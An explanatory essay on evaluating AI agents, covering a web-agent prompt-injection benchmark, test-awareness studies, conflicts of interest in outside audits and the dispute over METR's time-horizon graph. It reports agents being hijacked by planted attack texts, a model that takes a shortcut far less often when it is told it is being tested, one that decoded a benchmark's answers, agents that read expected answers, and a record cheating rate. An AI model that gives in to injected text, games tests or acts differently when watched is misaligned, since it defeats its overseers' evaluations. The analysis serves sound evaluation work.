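An agent can resist an attack because it recognises the trick, or because it isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on copies of popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The agents were given 18 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a calendar event. Each task was combined with 35 attack texts, placed where an outsider could write, such as the event's location field. The texts were written to persuade the agent to click a button or link to another site, and a single click counted as a successful attack.

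| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Llama has the second-lowest attack success rate, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks (four of 18). A buyer who looked only at the last column might choose it over Claude Sonnet 3.7, which completed nearly four times as many tasks and was hijacked only slightly more often. GPT-5's 13% attack success rate is much better evidence of resistance, because GPT-5 could clearly navigate the websites.

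Low ability may not fully explain Llama's result, because clicking a button is much easier than completing a task. Korgul and colleagues chose clicks as the measure partly to avoid guessing whether an agent had refused a long malicious task or failed at it. But an agent still has to find the attack text and operate the page. In 639 of the 3,780 attacked runs across all models, the agent encountered the text and then continued to the 35-step limit. If it never clicked, the run counts as a resisted attack even though the agent was making no progress.

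The figures are also less precise than they look. Llama's 22% success rate on the 18 ordinary tasks has an exact 95% interval of 6% to 48%. The published margins for attack success, about three points either way, treat the 630 attacks on each model as independent, although they reuse the same 18 tasks and 35 texts. Llama's gaps in attack success, four points to GPT-5 and three to Claude, may therefore be noise, but the difference between Llama and GPT-5 on ordinary tasks is too large to be.

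One remedy is to measure attack success only where the agent could have carried out the attacker's task. The team first gives the agent that task openly, as a user's request in the same environment, and repeats it a few times. It then calculates the attack success rate on the scenarios where the agent usually succeeded. Suppose two invented agents each face 200 attacks, and all successful attacks fall in scenarios that the agent could do when asked:

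| Agent | Successful attacks | Scenarios it could do when asked | Rate over all 200 | Rate where it was able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 50 | 10% | 40% |
| Y | 40 | 160 | 20% | 25% |

X looks safer than Y over all the scenarios, but it gives in more often when it is able to do what the attacker asks. Dividing the attack success rate by the success rate on ordinary tasks would be a mistaken way to estimate how often an agent gives in when able. For Llama it would give 17/22, or 77%, but the attacker's task was a click, which the agent may manage in many scenarios where it can't finish the user's task.

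The correction adds 1,000 trials per agent, with five open requests for each of 200 scenarios, and X's corrected rate still comes from only 50 scenarios, with an interval from 26% to 55%. The two rates also cover different scenarios, so a fair comparison has to use those that both agents can do, which may be few and mostly easy. An agent may refuse an open request because the request is harmful, so the team needs a harmless equivalent, such as a refund to a second test card. Even then, an agent that can do a job when asked may not manage it in the middle of another task.

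The uncorrected rate still matters because, if the shop used agent X today, it would lose money to 10% of such attacks, regardless of why the other attacks failed. The corrected rate shows the risk in the next upgrade, since attacks could succeed four times as often against a more capable model that is just as easy to persuade. The team should report both rates, along with the success rate on ordinary tasks.

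### When the agent recognises the test

Sometimes an agent behaves differently in a test than in live use, so the results disagree even when the grader is fair, the setups match and the tasks are realistic. Several studies from 2026 found signs of this, and the effect doesn't always go in the same direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2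 could look more honest in a test it recognises, because it would take the shortcut about a fifth as often as in a test it doesn't recognise.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for models whose reasoning most often misstated the test's purpose.

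That pattern could arise simply because the tests were harder than real use, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the instructions. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one moved scores substantially, in opposite directions. This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, because peralice's line mentions "agent behaviour", which hints at the purpose as well as revealing the test. However, the two studies used different tasks and models, so this explanation is a guess until someone tests both kinds of line on the same models.

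Evaluators can't work out how far to correct a model's scores just from how often it recognises tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge decided that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, also found that several Chinese models recognised safety tests and adjusted to them. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of test awareness.

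Recognizing a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes such a case, in which the model decoded the benchmark's answers.

To test whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour, a team can run the same tasks with different cues. The shop's test database might contain a customer called Test User, round prices and only one order per customer. The shop can run each task with these details and again with realistic ones, keeping the correct outcome the same, and compare the results. It can add a third version that tells the agent it is being tested, and a fourth that also explains the test's purpose. If the results differ by more than run noise, the test score is a poor guide to live behaviour. If they don't, recognition could still matter, because the agent may have spotted a cue that the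 shop left in every version. The agent's written reasoning is incomplete evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Real conversations lack many of these cues. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes removing identifying details from a recent release's conversations and replaying them with the new model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes this kind of simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. To replay refund conversations with a new model, the shop would also need a working copy of the database as it was when the conversations took place.

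### The decision on version B

The audit changed the first of the shop's three results. Version B had read the expected answer on four of the tasks it passed, and counting those as failures reduced its lead from six points to two. On the remaining disagreements, B won nine tasks and A won seven, for a p-value of 0.80. The combined evidence is now:

| Test | Result for version B | What it establishes |
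|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 72%, compared with 70% for A; 95% interval for the lead from −6 to +10 points | Neither version is clearly better |
| Regression suite | Three failures in 60; A would do this badly about 12% of the time | A regression is possible but unproven |
| Attacks | 8 of 200 succeeded; no test of A | B can be hijacked, but perhaps no more easily than A |

The only firm finding is that attackers can hijack version B. The two versions may still differ in ways that matter to the shop, so it has to decide which differences are worth more testing. That depends on what each kind of failure costs:

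net benefit of B = savings from fewer failures on hard requests − cost of extra failures on ordinary requests − cost of extra successful attacks

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, of which 1,000 are hard, and each failed request takes $6 of staff time to fix. B's two-point lead on hard requests then prevents 20 failures and saves $120 a month. But if B's success rate on ordinary requests is 95% instead of 98%, it causes 270 extra failures, which cost $1,620. A drop of a quarter of a point on ordinary requests would cancel the saving, and a suite of 60 tasks cannot detect a drop that small. If each of the 270 extra failures paid a $38 refund twice, the duplicate payments would total more than $10,000.

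The cost of attacks is harder to estimate. With 50 attacks a month and $150 lost to each success, every extra percentage point of attack success costs the shop $75 a month. But an attacker who finds a text that always works could use it 100 times before anyone notices, costing the shop $15,000. The shop's best protection is a limit in the refund tool, which helps with either version.

At these prices, the shop should keep version A for now. The likely gain from B is small, and the possible losses are much larger. But keeping A is not the same as being safe, because nobody has attacked A, and it is the version that customers use today. The first new runs should therefore be attacks on A:

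| Question | New runs | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is B easier to attack than A? | The original 200 attacks on A, then new adaptive attacks on both | For example, if the eight attacks fail on A and no others succeed, the difference is significant (p = 0.008) |
| Did B break the three tasks it failed? | Ten more trials of each task on both versions, 60 in all | For example, B fails a task six times and A never does |
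| Is B fit for release? | The shop's release rule, about 375 trials | No failures on critical tasks, and few enough on the rest |
| Did B need the answers it read? | Ten trials of the four tasks on both versions without the answers, 80 in all | B still passes them consistently, or it doesn't |

If A resists more attacks than B, the shop should check that A can send a refund to a second test card when a tester openly asks for one, because A's better result might only mean that it is less capable. If the attacks work equally well on both, the results give no reason to prefer A, and the shop has an urgent fault to fix in its live agent.

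The table leaves out which version is better on hard tasks because detecting a true two-point lead would take about 3,100 tasks, and a lead that size is worth only $120 a month. If each failed hard request cost the shop a customer worth $200, the same lead would be worth $4,000 a month, more than the $1,620 that B might lose on ordinary requests. The interval from −6 to +10 points would then run from a loss of $12,000 to a gain of $20,000, and the shop would have good reason to write more hard tasks before choosing.

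If B passes the release rule and resists attacks at least as well as A, the shop can offer it to a small share of customers, even without proof that it handles hard requests better. If B fails a critical task, for example by paying a customer twice, the shop should fix the fault and retest B, whatever it scored on the hard tasks.

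## Judge whether a claim about an agent rests on evidence

The shop decided to keep version A based on its test results, guesses about requests it had not yet seen, and prices for each kind of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues divide claims about test results in a similar way. A *descriptive* claim reports what happened in the test. An *inferential* claim extends the result to cases that nobody tested. An *evaluative* claim makes a judgement, such as that one system is better than another.

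They compare this with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the drug would help other people, the researchers need patients who resemble those people, and enough of them to rule out luck. To call the drug superior, they also have to decide that three-year survival is the right measure and how much side effects and price matter. A bigger trial wouldn't fix a comparison of two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other.

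"Version B passed 76 of 100 tasks" is a descriptive claim that requires only an accurate and complete record. "B handles hard refund requests better than A" also requires tasks that resemble those requests, a grader that treats both versions alike, and a lead too large to be explained by luck. "B is the better agent" requires all of this and a decision about what counts as better. One shop may care most about preventing double payments and another about keeping customers happy, so they could choose different versions even if they agree on every result.

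An evaluative claim can therefore depend partly on values, but whoever makes the claim should state them. If the shop writes that it would accept ten extra failed requests to prevent one false refund, a reader with other priorities can redo the calculation. Once the team knows which version it favours, values should not affect whether a trial counts as a pass.

### Questions to ask

These questions apply to most claims about agents:

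1. What did the evaluators measure, and how did they calculate it?
2. Which tasks did they use, and how did they choose them?
3. What did they compare the result with?
4. How uncertain is the result, and does the margin cover new tasks or only new runs?
5. Who or what graded the trials, and did anyone check the grader?
6. Who decided what to publish, and did they leave out any runs?
7. What result would have counted against the claim, and did the evaluators say so beforehand?
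8. Has anyone else repeated the test, preferably on different tasks?

A claim can be useful without good answers to all eight questions, but a test doesn't support a claim if no result would have counted against it. Suppose the shop's manager had already decided to release B because it is cheaper to run, and would have called it "better" at 76%, at 72% or at a tie. The manager should then give the lower running cost as the reason for the release.

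### Three claims about the refund agent

"B is better, 76% to 70%" accurately describes one run on 100 hard tasks, but the run is weak evidence that B is the better version. If the two versions were equally good, the tasks that only one of them passed would still split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The audit also found that B had read the expected answer on four of the tasks it passed. The team never said what result would have made it prefer A. Before the next comparison, it could write down that it will call B better on hard requests only if the whole 95% interval for B's lead on new tasks is above zero.

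"No attack succeeded in 50 attempts" may also be true, but weak attacks would produce the same result. By the rule of three, a success rate of up to about 6% per attempt is still plausible, and at that rate an attacker has a 79% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. The claim also lacks a comparison, such as results from the same attacks on B before the fixes. If each attack on the old version had an independent 4% chance of success, that version would have survived all 50 attempts 13% of the time. The team would need 74 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success against it. To call the agent safe enough, the shop also has to decide how many false refunds it can afford.

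The claim "users say it feels worse" fails nearly every question on the list. Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems, and users rarely explain what went wrong. Yet such feedback can reveal problems nobody thought to test, and it comes with real examples. Users complained about Claude Code before Anthropic had found the causes, so a team that dismisses complaints because its test results look fine can take weeks longer to find the cause.

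Counting the complaints helps a little. Suppose the shop got 5 in the week before a release and 12 in the week after, from the same number of conversations. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 14% of the time. Customers who hear about an update may also be quicker to blame it.

A complaint becomes a finding when someone turns it into a specific claim that could be false, then tests it. The team can ask each customer for the conversation, record which version handled it, and look for a pattern. Perhaps version B asks for the order number again after the identity check. The team writes a task for this situation and runs it 20 times on each version. If version B repeats the question in nine runs and version A in one, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.008). This establishes a fault in one situation, but to learn how many customers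 it affects, the shop can search its live conversations or assign customers to the two versions at random. If the fault doesn't appear in the test, the customers may still be right, because the test may not have recreated their conditions.

### Who controls the report

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to flatter an agent, but the developer may still control what the evaluator publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. METR says both sides understood informally that the review was a check for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it could publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns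 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The published post reported a record cheating rate, so OpenAI did not remove everything unflattering. Readers still have to take METR's word that nothing important is missing. They also have to trust the benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, because METR relied partly on them to judge the model's general level.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had different terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement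 because readers know where the gaps are, but they still can't check the conclusions, and METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A company that sells a defence and also tests it has a more direct conflict of interest. It chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, and it can withhold a bad result. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, note that vendors and the institutions that use agents both have an incentive to classify those agents favourably. Developers can overrate their own defences even when they aren't selling them. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated had attack success rates near zero in the papers that introduced them.

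A vendor's test can still be useful, since the vendor knows the product well. Hsu and colleagues would accept it as supporting evidence, but not as a substitute for testing the agent as the buyer has set it up. An agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts. Before buying a filter for its refund agent, the shop should ask for the vendor's attack texts, then have someone else write new attacks and run them with the filter in place.

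### Expert judgement and daily use

People who use an agent every day notice things that no grader checks. Anthropic says teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, use of their own product and intuition. The company first developed Claude Code this way, using feedback from staff and outside users, and added formal tests later. One of those tests looks for over-engineering, which a test of whether the code works would miss.

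Formal tests can also be the less accurate guide. Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 at first. Qodo was testing models on code written in a single attempt, so it missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. It then built new tests for agents.

The main objection to relying on experience is that one person sees few runs, usually knows which version is running, and remembers the striking runs. Anthropic found that informal methods stop working once an agent is in production and growing, because the team can't separate real regressions from noise or check hundreds of situations before a release. Reading transcripts catches subtle faults, but reviewers get tired and cover the material unevenly.

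A team can keep the expertise and remove some of these weaknesses by having several experts judge the same work against written criteria, without knowing which version produced it. Experts can also judge work that has no automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is a formal result, though it depends on one organisation's idea of a useful evaluation.

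### The dispute over METR's time-horizon graph

METR's best-known graph plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. In January 2026, one of the graph's main authors at METR put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. People cite the graph in arguments about investment, jobs and AI risk. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. METR did not comment to Transformer before publication, but its own notes address many of Witkin's objections.

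To calculate a horizon, METR estimates how long people need for each task, runs the model on it several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If every human time in the data is five times too long, h will be too.

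Much of the dispute about data concerns these human times. In the original study, 97 of the 170 tasks came from the HCAST set, for which METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. Witkin points out that METR recruited the engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although METR also offered bonuses for speed. When METR compared hired engineers with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

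METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its human times are probably longer than experts would need, because the hired engineers lacked context. It recommends treating a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. This narrows the claim to fit the data but doesn't make the times more accurate.

Defenders of the graph reply that an error in the human times doesn't affect the growth rate if it is the same for all tasks. Witkin objects that the error may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one minute to 16 hours over five years, doubling about every six months. If the short times are right but the long ones are five times too long, the true horizon at the end is 3.2 hours and the doubling time is about eight months. Such an error would change the forecast, but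 growth would still be rapid and exponential.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so some corrections make models look stronger. The doubling time could change if stronger engineers had worked on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

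Witkin is right that METR's published intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. In a March 2026 analysis, METR acknowledged this and estimated that correcting for it might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. METR had also just corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

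Another objection is that models may have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could check, 11 had public solutions and another ten contained public tasks. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, by its estimate about 15% of its current suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The recalculation addresses only part of the objection, because Witkin's count appears to include more tasks than METR removed.

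METR has conceded that it had too few long tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR states on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, which is almost no evidence of how it handles long ones. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

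New tasks can also change the estimated trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the old and enlarged suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent evidence for the trend.

METR's January note also rejects several common readings of the graph. For example, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely hand an agent any task shorter than four hours. Horizons vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. For Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

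These warnings don't fully answer Witkin, who also criticises METR's publicity. METR's summary described the measure as the length of tasks that agents can complete, without mentioning the 50% success rate. Witkin would have given more prominence to results on the half of the tasks that METR rated "messiest", or most like real work. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at those tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The best result for the headline depends partly on what readers want to know. A company deciding whether to replace staff needs the results on messy tasks, while a researcher tracking progress may prefer those on the full set.

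Even a correct time horizon can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but they found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

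The graph is good evidence that models have improved exponentially on software tasks like METR's. The trend held up in two outside reanalyses, so Witkin's advice to discard the graph goes too far. The graph is much weaker evidence for any one model's time horizon, and it can't show when agents will be able to do whole jobs.

### Reliability profiles in finance

In a September 2026 draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for claims about agents in banks and other financial companies. The company would state how much the agent does without human approval, what setting it works in, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls limit it, instead of calling the agent reliable. The group includes staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that would sponsor the scheme.

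The company could state in its refund agent's profile that the agent handles returns from the past thirty days, may refund up to $100 to the original card, and needs staff approval for anything larger. Each part of this claim could be false. If the logs show that staff approve every large refund within seconds and never reject one, the agent is effectively working without approval, and the company has to say so.

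The profile reports task success, consistency, rule-breaking and recovery from errors separately, with no combined score. The company sets minimum results, called *floors*, before testing. Failing a safety floor blocks the profile even if the agent completes nearly every task. The company must therefore commit to its values before it knows which version they favour, and readers know in advance what would count against the claim.

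The form also shows how independent the evidence is:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asserted | The company describes the agent from its own documents and settings, without running it |
| Validated | The company tests its own agent |
| Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests |

Different parts of the claim can reach different levels, and the overall level is the lowest of them. Comparing the agent with another company's requires a further test in a shared environment with hidden tasks. In the draft's examples, a profile expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

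The proposal is still untested. Hsu and colleagues first want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They have not settled who would qualify as an outside assessor or how many times to repeat a test. The number of repeats affects how strict a floor is. One of their example floors requires that a programming agent attempt no catastrophic action during testing, and like the shop's hard gate, it becomes harder to meet with every extra run.
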